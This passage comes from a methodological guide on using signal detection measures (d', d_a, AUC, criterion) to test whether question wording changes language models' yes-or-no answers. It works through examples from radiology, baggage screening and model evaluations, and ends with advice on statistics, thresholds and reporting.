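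When a threshold moves along a line of slope s, d' changes by 2(1 − s)/(1 + s) times the change in c. That factor is 0.5 for a slope of 0.6 and 0.22 for a slope of 0.8. In Zhou's earthquake experiment, a pure threshold shift would produce the falls in both c and d' if the slope were 0.72. But unequal spread doesn't explain the higher d' that Mill and O'Connor found under "old?" in their second experiment. With a slope of about 0.8, which is typical of recognition memory, the shift in c would have changed d' by about 0.03, but the actual difference was 0.18.

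An observer who can discriminate may appear unable to if their threshold is lenient enough. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, give the example of an observer with weak but real discrimination whose hit and false-alarm rates are equal at one threshold, so d' is 0. They also reanalysed 11 datasets in which people judged whether a faint pattern or letter was present. From confidence ratings, they estimated that the evidence was on average about 1.5 times as spread out when the target was present (a slope of about 0.66). In 10 of the 11 datasets, d' overstated discrimination more for people with stricter thresholds.

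### The corrected measure

The measure d_a allows for unequal spread:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s z(FA)]

d_a is the distance between the two distributions' averages divided by the root mean square of their standard deviations. In the example, that is 2/1.37, or 1.46, at both thresholds. When s is 1, d_a equals d'. d_a also replaces d' in the formula for AUC, which is the share of a standard bell curve below d_a/√2, or 0.85 here.

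The s should multiply z(FA), as it does in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019), which takes the formula from Macmillan and Creelman's standard textbook. Cacioli defines s in the same way but multiplies z(H) by it, which would be correct if s were the inverse ratio, 1.67 in the example. With s = 0.6, the misprinted formula gives 2.15 at the strict threshold and 1.28 at the lenient one, a bigger error than using d' causes.

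Some results in earlier sections don't have this problem. Laubrock calculated d' from the AUC rather than from a single pair of rates, so the resulting d' doesn't depend on where the model's threshold was.

### The baggage screeners

Sterchi and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, in an experiment where 31 professional airport screeners looked at 128 X-ray images of bags. Half of the bags contained a prohibited item, such as a gun or a knife. The screeners decided as they would at work for two of the four blocks of images, and for the other two they were told to call a bag harmless only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. This instruction is close to an absence question because it makes "harmless" the verdict that needs evidence.

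Ten of the screeners hardly changed how many bags they rejected. The researchers excluded these ten because they wanted to know what happens to d' when the threshold moves. The other 21 had more hits and more false alarms under the second instruction. Half of the prohibited items were familiar to them from training, and the rest were new.

| Items and instruction | H | FA | d' | d_a (slope 0.6) |
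|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, as at work | 0.79 | 0.09 | 2.25 | 2.03 |
| Familiar, more liberal | 0.90 | 0.25 | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| New, as at work | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.63 | 1.28 |
| New, more liberal | 0.71 | 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.19 |

The fall in d' was significant for both familiar items (p = 0.041) and new ones (p = 0.002), but the changes in d_a were not (p = 0.714 and 0.383).

The liberal instruction probably didn't make the screeners worse. They spent longer on the images (an average of 11.2 seconds instead of 6.8 on harmless bags they judged correctly), and the extra time should have helped if it had any effect. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the prohibited items about as often under both instructions. But with only 21 people, the experiment could have missed a small decline, especially for the new items.

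The slope of 0.6 came from earlier studies of baggage screening. In a second experiment, confidence ratings from 122 screeners gave an average slope of 0.54. Sterchi and colleagues caution that slopes may differ in other tasks, and that the slope probably gets closer to 1 as discrimination gets worse. They recommend calculating d_a with a slope of 0.5 as well as d', since the true slope in baggage screening probably lies between 0.5 and 1.

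### More data makes the error look more certain

Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, simulated memory experiments in which people had the same discrimination in two conditions but different thresholds. Any difference found in discrimination was therefore false, and a sound measure should find one in about 5% of experiments. With a slope of 0.8, 100 participants and 256 trials per condition, d' produced a false difference in practically every experiment, while d_a produced one in about 5%.

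Spurious differences in d' were detected less often with fewer participants or trials, because the experiments had less power. They are a particular danger with language models, since an evaluator can easily run a million trials. The spurious difference will then be highly significant, and it will replicate.

d_a has limits too. Levi and colleagues had to estimate the slope separately for each simulated person from confidence ratings. Using 0.8 for everyone worked only if the true slope was exactly 0.8, and in real memory tests it ranges from 0.5 to above 1. With 100 participants but only 64 trials per condition, the rate of false findings for d_a rose to about 10%. It was also too high when the evidence did not follow bell curves.

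AUC can also mislead. Researchers often estimate it by joining a few ROC points with straight lines, which cuts off some of the area under the curve. The amount lost depends on where the points lie, so the estimate changes with the threshold. In the simulations with the largest threshold shift and the most data, this produced false findings nearly every time. The problem should be much smaller for a model whose preference between "yes" and "no" can be measured on every case, because the curve then has hundreds of points.

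### When the change in threshold also changes the evidence

Even the right formula fails if the supposed threshold change alters what the observer is judging. Cacioli's experiment on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses words, shows how this can happen.

Three small models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, giving 168,000 answers. Cacioli treated a model's correct answers as the targets and its incorrect answers as the non-targets, and used the average log-probability of the words in each answer as the evidence. A high AUC meant the model gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its mistakes. Temperature was expected to work like a change in rewards, moving the criterion without changing AUC.

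Raising the temperature changed both the decision criterion, c, and AUC. From the lowest temperature to the highest, AUC rose by between 0.071 and 0.146, depending on the model and the set of questions. For the base version of Llama 3 on one set, c went from −2.51 to −1.43 and AUC from 0.751 to 0.857, while accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

Signal detection analysis can give the wrong answer when the sampling temperature changes, because temperature can change AUC even when the model itself has not changed. At a low temperature, the model nearly always gives its most probable answer, so its mistakes have almost as high a probability as its correct answers. Raising the temperature makes it also give improbable answers, many of them wrong. AUC rises because the low probabilities of these mistakes make them easier to distinguish from correct answers.

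A reworded question could do the same to a model that writes a description or reason before its verdict. If the wording changes what the model writes, the verdict is based on different evidence, and a change in d' or AUC no longer shows how well the model could read the original case. Cacioli also instructed the models to be cautious. The criterion moved by at most 0.11, d_a fell by 0.11 to 0.25, and the two instruction-tuned models refused to answer 8.0% and 10.6% of the questions.

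The slopes in this experiment ran from 0.52 to 0.84, which suggests that evidence varied more among correct answers than among incorrect ones. That conclusion is shaky for the base model, because its slope was 0.78 on one set of questions, but fitting two bell curves to the same data gave an equivalent slope of 1.17. A follow-up paper, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), added a fourth model and grouped the confidence values differently, and its slopes ran from 0.78 to 1.18.

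In the follow-up, another measure of how well confidence tracks correctness hardly changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 for three of the four models. The rise in AUC may therefore be less general than it first seemed. Accuracy still fell as the temperature rose.

The first paper also had a faulty automatic scorer, which often rejected correct answers that came inside longer sentences. Cacioli had assumed that this affected every condition equally, but a check against human judgments showed that the scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Such a scorer could produce a false framing effect if one wording drew longer answers than another.

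### Rates of 0% and 100%

The usual remedy for a rate of exactly 0 or 1 is the log-linear correction, which Zhou used. It turns zero false alarms on 100 clear films into a rate of 0.5/101, or about 0.5%.

The corrected d' depends on the size of the test as well as on the observer. A perfect observer gets a d' of 3.96 on a test with 20 films of each kind, 5.16 with 100 and 6.58 with 1,000.

The correction can also make a threshold shift look like a gain in discrimination. In McLaughlin and colleagues' test, MedGemma found 6 of 50 pneumonias with the answer options in one order and 25 in the other, with no false alarms in either order. With the correction, d' rises from 1.20 to 2.33. But a model with a d' of 2.33 throughout could easily produce the same counts. Per 50 clear films, it would raise an average of about 0.01 false alarms at the stricter threshold and 0.5 at the more lenient one,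 a difference too small for a test of this size to detect.

### Models that always give the same answer

If a model answers "yes" to everything, its hit and false-alarm rates are both 1, and d' should be 0. The correction gives exactly 0 only if the test has equal numbers of both kinds of case. With 100 nodule films and 1,000 clear ones, a model that reports a nodule on every film gets a d' of −0.71, and one that never reports a nodule gets +0.71. If a change in wording moved a model from always reporting a nodule to never reporting one, an evaluator would see a large improvement in discrimination, even though the model's answers didn't depend on the films under either wording.

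Even a correct d' of 0 doesn't show whether a model has no useful evidence or has a threshold so extreme that the evidence never affects its answer. Some of the vision-language models that Rayeed and colleagues asked to match photographs of animals had a d' of 0 and an accuracy of 50%, the same scores a model would get by always saying "yes". Qwen3-0.6B, for example, always answered "yes" in Villuri and colleagues' logic test, even though it ranked the conclusions well.

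### Answers too certain to change

An easy test can hide the effect of a question's wording, as with Huang's moral dilemmas. The invented radiologist, with a d' of about 2, changed the verdict on 48 of 200 films when c moved from +0.49 to −0.49. An observer with a d' of 5 would change the verdict on only about 4 films after the same shift.

Estimates of d' are also least reliable when scores are nearly perfect. On a test with 100 nodule films, missing two nodules instead of one lowers d' by 0.21, while missing 31 instead of 30 lowers it by 0.03. Perfect scores make some measures impossible to calculate. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell word pairs they had generated from pairs they had been given. In some conditions, the models made no mistakes to compare with their correct answers, so a measure of their confidence was undefined.

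### Pooling unlike cases

Mixing easy and hard cases can make the spread of evidence unequal even if it is equal within each group. Suppose half of the nodules are obvious, with a d' of 3, half are faint, with a d' of 1, and the evidence is equally spread within each half. If the evaluator scores all of the films together, d' falls from 1.86 at a false-alarm rate of 0.05 to 1.51 at a rate of 0.30. This is close to the fall in the first example, and again only the threshold has moved. Scoring the obvious and faint nodules separately would give d' values of 3 and 1 at both thresholds.

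Mixing cases with different thresholds makes discrimination look worse than it is. Suppose a model has a d' of 2 for both pneumonia and fractures but is strict about pneumonia (c = +1) and lenient about fractures (c = −1). Its hit rate is 0.50 for pneumonia and 0.98 for fractures, and its false-alarm rates are 0.02 and 0.50. With equal numbers of each, the pooled rates are 0.74 and 0.26, which give a d' of only 1.28. A wording that pushed the two thresholds further apart would lower the pooled d' further, even if the d' for each condition stayed at 2.

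### What a single yes or no cannot show

One yes-or-no answer per case yields one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. These two numbers can't determine three unknowns: the distance between the two distributions' averages, the ratio of their spreads, and the threshold. Any pair of rates therefore fits many different observers. Every measure based on a single pair, including plain accuracy, therefore assumes a particular shape for the ROC curve, as *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* points out.

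Asking a second question about the same cases gives a second pair of rates, but it also adds a second threshold to the unknowns. If both rates rise or both fall, there is always some slope that would make the change a pure threshold shift:

s = change in z(H) / change in z(FA)

The evaluator can then check whether that slope is plausible. Most of the average slopes measured in people and models are between about 0.5 and 1.2. Zhou's result requires a slope of 0.72, which is within that range, so the yes-or-no answers aren't enough to tell whether discrimination changed. If one rate rises while the other falls, the slope is negative, and no threshold shift can explain the result.

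When McLaughlin and colleagues asked MedGemma about any abnormality instead of pneumonia, false alarms rose far more than hits. A threshold shift alone could explain this only if the slope were about 0.15. Even with a slope of 0.5, a threshold shift would have produced about 39 hits on the second question, whereas the model had 31. The estimate is uncertain because the first question drew only one false alarm, but unequal spread is unlikely to account for a gap of that size.

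## How should an evaluator test for framing effects and report them?

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the wording of a question changes a model's answers about nodules. It could ask "Is there a nodule?" and "Is this film free of nodules?" about a few hundred films and count the contradictions. A better test would rule out the possible causes one at a time, because the count alone wouldn't show why the answers changed.

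### Choose the films

Every film needs a known answer, and the set needs films both with and without a nodule, because the false-alarm rate is measured on the films without one. The two groups should be as alike as possible apart from the nodule. If the nodule films come from a cancer ward and the clear ones from a visa office, a model can score well by recognising where each film came from.

The erased and control-edited copies that Gurram and colleagues made are the closest match available, followed by unedited images of the same patient with and without the finding. Looser matching can mislead. For example, the same study's unedited lesion-free colonoscopy images showed normal bowel landmarks, but polyps were not always photographed at those landmarks, so a model could partly use location to tell which images had polyps.

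With text, an evaluator can keep the required knowledge the same and change only the facts that decide the answer. Dong and colleagues did this for 1,256 of their 1,880 questions, which present each tool once in a situation where it helps and once where it doesn't. If a model ignores the situation, its preference for "yes" is equally strong both times. If it takes the situation into account but has a low threshold for "yes", it may still answer "yes" both times, but its preference is stronger where the tool helps.

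Some of the films without a nodule should look as if they might contain one. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, showed two Claude models optical illusions along with control drawings that lacked the feature causing the illusion. The Fraser spiral is a set of circles that look like a spiral because of a twist in the drawing. The models said it was a spiral in at least 94% of calls, even when the drawing lacked the twist. Without the control, an evaluator would have taken those answers as evidence that the models saw the illusion.

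The evaluator should also set some films aside before testing, because any threshold has to be chosen using films that aren't counted in the final scores.

### Write questions that are true opposites

Each presence question should have an absence question that differs from it in as few words as possible, so that a difference between the answers has few possible causes. The opposite of "Is there a nodule?" is "Is this film free of nodules?" rather than "Is this film normal?", because a film without nodules can still show pneumonia.

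An evaluator should test three or more question pairs to tell whether an effect comes from absence questions in general or from one unusual word. In Dong and colleagues' test, the word "avoid" was enough to reverse two models' apparent criterion.

Each yes-no question should then appear in two versions, one with "yes" printed first and one with "no" first. A second set of prompts replaces the words with letters and swaps both the print order and the letters' meanings. Huang (2026) recommends the letters in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, another account of the moral-dilemma experiments, because yes-no questions alone can't reveal verdict attachment.

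Three pairs of questions make 12 yes-no prompts and 24 letter prompts, or 7,200 calls for 200 films. Each call should start a new conversation so that the model can't make one answer agree with another. The evaluator should also run the prompts in mixed order. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found that readings of one unchanged model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. If one wording ran on Monday and the other on Tuesday, a difference of that size could be mistaken for a framing effect.

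An evaluator should run some prompts twice without changing anything. Kaplan calls this a null test because the true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On one set of questions, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 model versions, about as many as expected by chance. If far more than 5% of an evaluator's null tests are significant, the intervals are too narrow.

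### Collect more than a yes or no

If the provider reveals the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no", the evaluator can plot the whole ROC curve instead of one point at no extra cost. The evaluator should add up the probabilities of all common spellings of each answer, including capitalised ones and ones with a space in front. If the probabilities are hidden, the evaluator can ask for a rating from 0 to 100 instead and reverse the ends of the scale in half of the prompts.

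Without a graded score, the evaluator has to rely on d'. Miyoshi and colleagues found that d' was on average 29% higher than d_a calculated from confidence ratings.

Finally, the model should describe in its own words whether the film shows a nodule, without being given answer options. A second model should then sort the descriptions into "reported", "not reported" and "no clear commitment". Huang recommends keeping the last category and passing those cases to a person instead of forcing a verdict.

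An evaluator should also check the sorting model. Kaplan compared an automatic classifier's labels with those of reviewers who had not seen the classifier's labels. The two agreed on 96% of the replies that took a clear position, but the classifier tended to assign a category even to replies based on a misunderstanding of the question. The evaluator should run this check separately for each wording, because if the classifier makes more mistakes on one wording, the resulting difference can look like a framing effect.

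### Score each framing separately

The evaluator recodes every answer as "nodule reported" or "not reported", then calculates discrimination (d') and the criterion for each wording. The evaluator checks the sign of d' first, because the criterion can't be interpreted until inverted answers and scoring errors have been ruled out.

Graded scores give the AUC directly. With ratings, the slope s of the ROC curve gives d_a and a matching criterion, which *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* sets out:

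c_a = −[√2 s / (√(1 + s²) (1 + s))] × [z(H) + z(FA)]

When s is 1, the factor in front is one half and c_a is the ordinary c.

### Why 200 films can't show that discrimination is equal

The invented radiologist had a hit rate of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 0.07 on the presence question, and 0.93 and 0.31 on the absence question, with 100 films of each kind. The standard error of d' follows from those rates and the numbers of films:

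SE(d')² = H(1 − H)/(n₁ φ(z(H))²) + FA(1 − FA)/(n₀ φ(z(FA))²)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of nodule films and clear films, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the given point. The standard error of d' is about 0.23 for both questions. Because d' is the difference between two terms and the criterion is half their sum, the criterion's standard error is half as large, about 0.12.

If the two questions had been asked about separate sets of films, the standard error of a difference would be √2 times that of a single estimate, or 0.16 for c and 0.33 for d'. The criterion moved by 0.98, about six standard errors, so chance can't explain it. The observed difference in d' is zero, but its 95% interval runs from −0.64 to +0.64, so discrimination might have fallen from 1.97 to 1.33, a serious loss.

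A test of this size would usually miss such a loss. Kaplan explains that the smallest difference a test has an 80% chance of detecting is 2.8 standard errors, which is about 0.9 here. If an evaluator wrote "the wording shifted the threshold but had no significant effect on discrimination", the lack of significance would mostly reflect the small sample of 200 films.

A shift in threshold can also change what counts as significant. Schwarz (2021), in *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance*, gives an example with 14 targets and 14 non-targets. An observer with 10 hits and 4 false alarms has a d' of 1.13 and a standard error of 0.50, so the interval excludes zero. With a laxer criterion, 13 hits and 9 false alarms give almost the same d', 1.10, but the standard error is 0.61 and the interval includes zero. Someone comparing the two P values would conclude that the observer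 can detect the target under only one of the criteria. (The formula is also unreliable with so few cases.)

### Testing for equivalence

To show that two wordings leave discrimination practically the same, the evaluator must decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe the usual method, two one-sided tests. One tests whether any rise is smaller than the chosen bound, and the other whether any fall is. Both tests are significant at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the bounds. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, likewise bases the bounds on the smallest effect of interest.

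For the radiologist, ±0.3 might be a sensible bound for d'. A fall of 0.3 from 1.97 would lower the best possible accuracy on balanced films from about 84% to 80%. A much tighter bound would be hard to justify, since Laubrock found that stating a base rate and swapping the order of the answers each changed d' by about 0.15 on average.

The 90% interval for the example is ±0.54, so the result establishes neither a difference nor equivalence. Tomek and colleagues call such data inconclusive, and evaluators should report them that way. With large samples, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

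When there is no agreed bound, a report can give the narrowest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, as Kaplan does. Readers can then judge the result against their own idea of what matters. Reporting this range also makes it harder to choose a convenient bound after seeing the data.

### What pairing gains

The calculation so far does not account for the fact that both questions were about the same 200 films. A film that is hard under one wording is usually hard under the other, so much of the random variation from the choice of films cancels out when we subtract one result from the other.

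For a simple average such as the hit rate, the evaluator takes the difference between the two answers for each film and applies the formula that *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation (2026)* takes from earlier work:

SE = √(variance of the differences / n)

In the example, 24 of the 100 nodule films changed from unreported to reported and none changed back. The hit rate therefore rose by 24 points, with a margin of error of 8 points. Treating the answers as independent would widen that margin to 10.

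For discrimination, pairing helps most when the scores are graded:

| Data | 95% margin for the difference in d' | 90% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-no answers, treated as independent | ±0.64 | ±0.54 |
| Yes-no answers, paired by film | ±0.50 | ±0.42 |
| Graded scores, treated as independent | ±0.49 | ±0.41 |
| Graded scores, paired by film | ±0.16 | ±0.13 |

The second row assumes that each film gives the same evidence under both questions. The last row assumes a correlation of 0.9 between the two AUCs, which is plausible if the wordings rank the films in nearly the same order. Only the last row could meet a bound of ±0.3. An evaluator using unpaired yes-no answers would need about 1,000 films of each kind for an 80% chance of meeting that bound.

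### Resample films, not calls

The easiest way to get a paired interval for AUC, d_a or c is the bootstrap. The evaluator draws 100 nodule films and 100 clear films at random from the test set, allowing repeats and keeping all of each film's answers together, then recalculates the difference between the wordings. After doing this a few thousand times, the evaluator reports the range of the middle 95% of the differences.

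Resampling single calls would treat 36 answers about one film as if they came from 36 films. If those answers were all alike, the standard error would be too small by a factor of six. If some patients contributed several films, the evaluator should resample patients. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for such clustered data, and the software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters. Huang's intervals rest on at most 18 dilemmas, no matter how many of the 1.35 million calls they use.

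More calls per film reduce the randomness in each answer, but not the uncertainty about films outside the test. Intervals of this kind also don't cover untested wordings. The report should show the spread across the six wordings, which gives some idea of how results might differ with a seventh.

Six wordings also allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and one of them may well be significant by chance. *evalci* adjusts the P values for all the comparisons, including any that an evaluator might leave out of the report.

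The number of positive cases often limits a study. *Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy* needed 112 malignant cases to have an 80% chance of ruling out a ten-point drop from a 90% hit rate. The planners expected 30% of cases to be malignant, so they needed 373 in total. At 5%, they would have needed 2,240.

### Compare models on the same part of the curve

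An evaluator can't rank two models by their hit rates on one prompt, because the prompt also affects the threshold. In Gurram and colleagues' test, GPT-6.1 Sol was correct on 88.8% of the lesion images and Gemini 4 Argon on 87.4%. On unedited images without a lesion, GPT-6.1 Sol reported a lesion 30.9% of the time and Gemini 9.0%.

If GPT-6.1 Sol raised as few false alarms as Gemini, it would find about 65% of the lesions assuming equally spread evidence, or about 76% assuming an ROC slope of 0.6. Gemini would still find more under either assumption. Some of the false alarms may have been correct, though, since at least seven of the nine commercial models reported a finding on 26 of the 288 supposedly lesion-free images.

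The same reasoning applies to comparisons with radiologists. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial AI system with 1,258 trained readers in the British screening programme, using a test set with a high proportion of cancers. Lunit, which developed the system, funded the article.

| Breast-level result | Average reader | AI, developer's threshold | AI, readers' false-alarm rate |
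|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 87.5% | 88.7% | 92.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 20.8% | 12.6% | About 20.8% |

At the developer's threshold, the AI's and the readers' hit rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.62), but the AI raised far fewer false alarms. When Taib and colleagues lowered the AI's threshold until its false-alarm rate matched the readers', it found more cancers. The difference just missed significance when they scored whole breasts (p = 0.051), but was clear when the AI and the readers also had to mark the cancer's location correctly (90.9% for the AI against 83.2% for the readers).

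The AUCs were 0.942 for the AI and 0.878 for the readers, but the true gap is probably smaller. Taib and colleagues joined the ROC points with straight lines, which underestimates the area more for the readers, who used a five-point scale, than for the AI, which used a scale from 0 to 100. If the evidence is equally spread for positive and negative cases, the readers' average hit and false-alarm rates imply an AUC of about 0.92. The comparison at a matched false-alarm rate avoids this problem.

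Studies that test whether a new system is at least nearly as good as an old one need a margin for how much worse it can be. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification of normal exams* allowed a loss of 0.05 in AUC. That would be generous for a change of wording, because it would let the invented radiologist's AUC fall from 0.92 to 0.87, and d' from 1.97 to about 1.58. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes how to calculate how many readers and cases a given margin requires.

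If a model gives only yes-no answers, the evaluator can't match its threshold to another model's. If it has more hits and fewer false alarms than the other model, it discriminates better. If it has more of both, the evaluator can calculate d_a for a range of plausible slopes and see whether the ranking holds. If the ranking changes, the evaluator can't tell from the data which model is better.

### Set the threshold from the costs

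Where the threshold should be depends on how common nodules are and how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the share of films with a nodule, and let a miss be as bad as w false alarms. With equally spread evidence, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

c = ln[(1 − p)/(p w)] / d'

Suppose 50 in 1,000 films have a nodule and the hospital considers a miss as bad as 20 false alarms. The best c for the invented radiologist is then about −0.03, almost exactly midway between the thresholds that the two questions produced.

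| Threshold | Nodules missed per 1,000 films | False alarms | Cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence question, c = +0.49 | 15.5 | 66.5 | 377 |
| Absence question, c = −0.49 | 3.5 | 294.5 | 365 |
| Best threshold, c = −0.03 | 7.8 | 160 | 316 |

The two questions have nearly the same weighted error here, but which one is better depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss were only as bad as 5 false alarms, the presence question would have less than half the weighted error of the absence question, and if it were as bad as 50, the absence question would have much less.

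The base rate has to come from the setting where the model will be used. On the test set, where half of the films have a nodule, the same costs would give a threshold of c = −1.52. A hospital that used that threshold for screening would get about 668 false alarms per 1,000 films.

A simpler rule applies when a model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the films it rates at 30% have a nodule. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* (Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025) cites the standard version, which is to act when the probability exceeds L/(L + P), where L is the loss from acting on a healthy person and P is the benefit of acting on a sick one. If P is 20 times L, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

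Many studies instead choose the threshold that maximises H − FA, the Youden index. The index gives both rates equal weight, which implicitly assumes a particular ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm. Of the 663,606 patients whose mammograms Pamova and colleagues analysed, 2.9% had a suspected cancer. At that rate, maximising the index is the right choice only if a miss is as bad as about 33 false alarms.

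Pamova and colleagues' own method raised the highest hit rate among their three systems from 72% to 99% and lowered the lowest specificity from 75% to 48%. Their modified formula is hard to defend because it sets the threshold where two curves cross rather than where expected loss is lowest. They also claim in their summary that false positives fell threefold, which contradicts the drop in specificity.

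Whichever rule the evaluator uses, they must set the threshold on one set of films and test it on another. Otherwise the threshold will partly fit the quirks of those films and look better than it is. The evaluator may also need to reset the threshold for new equipment. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, one threshold flagged 5.0% of cases from Philips machines and 23.5% from Siemens machines. The AI would have missed 16 cancers found in ordinary screening, 12 of them imaged on Philips machines.

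### Which remedy?

**Adjusting the threshold** on labelled films is the most direct remedy, and the only one that takes into account how bad each kind of error is. It requires a graded score, and it can't help a model that ranks the films badly. Cacioli suggests changing the sampling temperature for models that answer too liberally, but that is a poor substitute because it also changes AUC and accuracy.

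The same adjustment doesn't suit every model. Dong and colleagues found that making models more likely to act raised accuracy in those that were initially reluctant and lowered it in those that were initially permissive.

If the evaluator has no labelled films, asking both questions and averaging the graded scores cancels a steady preference for an answer word. For the invented radiologist, the average would put c at 0 and raise accuracy on the test set from 81% to 84%. Even plain yes-no answers become more useful in pairs:

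| Answers to the two questions | Nodule films | Clear films |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule reported both times | 69 | 7 |
| Answers contradict each other | 24 | 24 |
| Nodule reported neither time | 7 | 69 |

The films with contradictory answers are half nodules and half clear, so these are the ones to send to a person. Averaging the results from the presence and absence questions doubles the number of calls and doesn't correct any tendency to under-report nodules under both framings. If the model ignores the negation in the absence question, averaging also combines good evidence from one question with reversed evidence from the other.

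An evaluator can try to measure the bias directly by calibrating with content-free inputs. The evaluator replaces the case with something meaningless, such as "N/A" or an empty string, measures how strongly the model favours "yes", and corrects the real answers by that amount. A variant called batch calibration subtracts the average score of a batch of real cases instead. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning (2026)* shows that these methods all amount to moving one cut-off on the log-odds between two answers.

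Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, compared content-free calibration and batch calibration with their own method, which subtracts average scores computed on 100 labelled questions, evenly divided between the possible answers. On a yes-no reading test, Llama 3.1 8B was right 59.0% of the time. Content-free calibration added 11.8 points, batch calibration 26.5 and their method 28.9. On four-choice questions, content-free calibration lowered the same model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14.0 points, which suggests that a model's response to a content-free input such as "N/A" is not always a good guide to its bias on real questions.

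When Bhatt and Ivanova applied a correction from one prompt format to another, it kept at least 80% of its benefits in only 65 of 624 cases. A correction for "Is there a nodule?" may therefore do little for "Can you see a nodule?", so the evaluator has to calibrate each wording separately.

Batch calibration also works poorly when the target is rare. If 5% of the films have a nodule, the average score across all films is close to the average for clear films, and a threshold set there would flag about 46% of the clear films. Bhatt and Ivanova's balanced set avoids this, but it puts the threshold near the midpoint regardless of how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm.

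Free-text answers are very useful for finding the source of a bias, and they need no labelled cases. But they don't change the model's default level of caution, so on their own they don't put the threshold where a hospital needs it. They also give no graded score unless they include a confidence rating.

### When framing should count against a model

A pure threshold effect isn't evidence that a model discriminates worse, but it can still be a fault in the product. It matters little to a hospital that receives the model's scores and has its own labelled films, because the hospital can set the threshold for the one wording it uses. A doctor who types a question into a chatbot sees only the answer, so the wording sets the threshold. The invented observer would then miss 31% of nodules with one question and 7% with the other.

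Some products fall between these two cases because they offer a few fixed settings, such as the sensitivity-optimised and specificity-optimised modes in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*. Users can choose a setting, but they can't correct the threshold if a question's framing shifts it within that setting.

An evaluator should report both discrimination, which shows what the model could do with a well-placed threshold, and performance as delivered. The performance results should include the hit and false-alarm rates for every wording that users are likely to try, and the loss under the worst one. If users can't move the threshold, the evaluator should use performance as delivered to decide whether the model is fit for use.

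### Reporting checklist

- The model version, test dates, sampling settings and reasoning setting, with the amount of reasoning that actually took place.
- The full text of every prompt, including print orders and labels.
- The number of cases with and without the target, their source, and how closely the two groups match.
- Counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections for each framing, after recoding.
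- AUC or d_a for each framing, with the slope, and the criterion.
- The separate pulls toward an answer word, a printed position and a verdict.
- Refusals, unreadable answers and answers without a clear commitment, for each framing.
- Paired differences between framings, with intervals that resample cases, the equivalence bound, and whether the evaluator chose it in advance.
- The share of cases on which the verdict changed between framings, next to the share that changed when the same prompt ran twice.
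- Any threshold or calibration, with the costs, the base rate and the separate data behind it.
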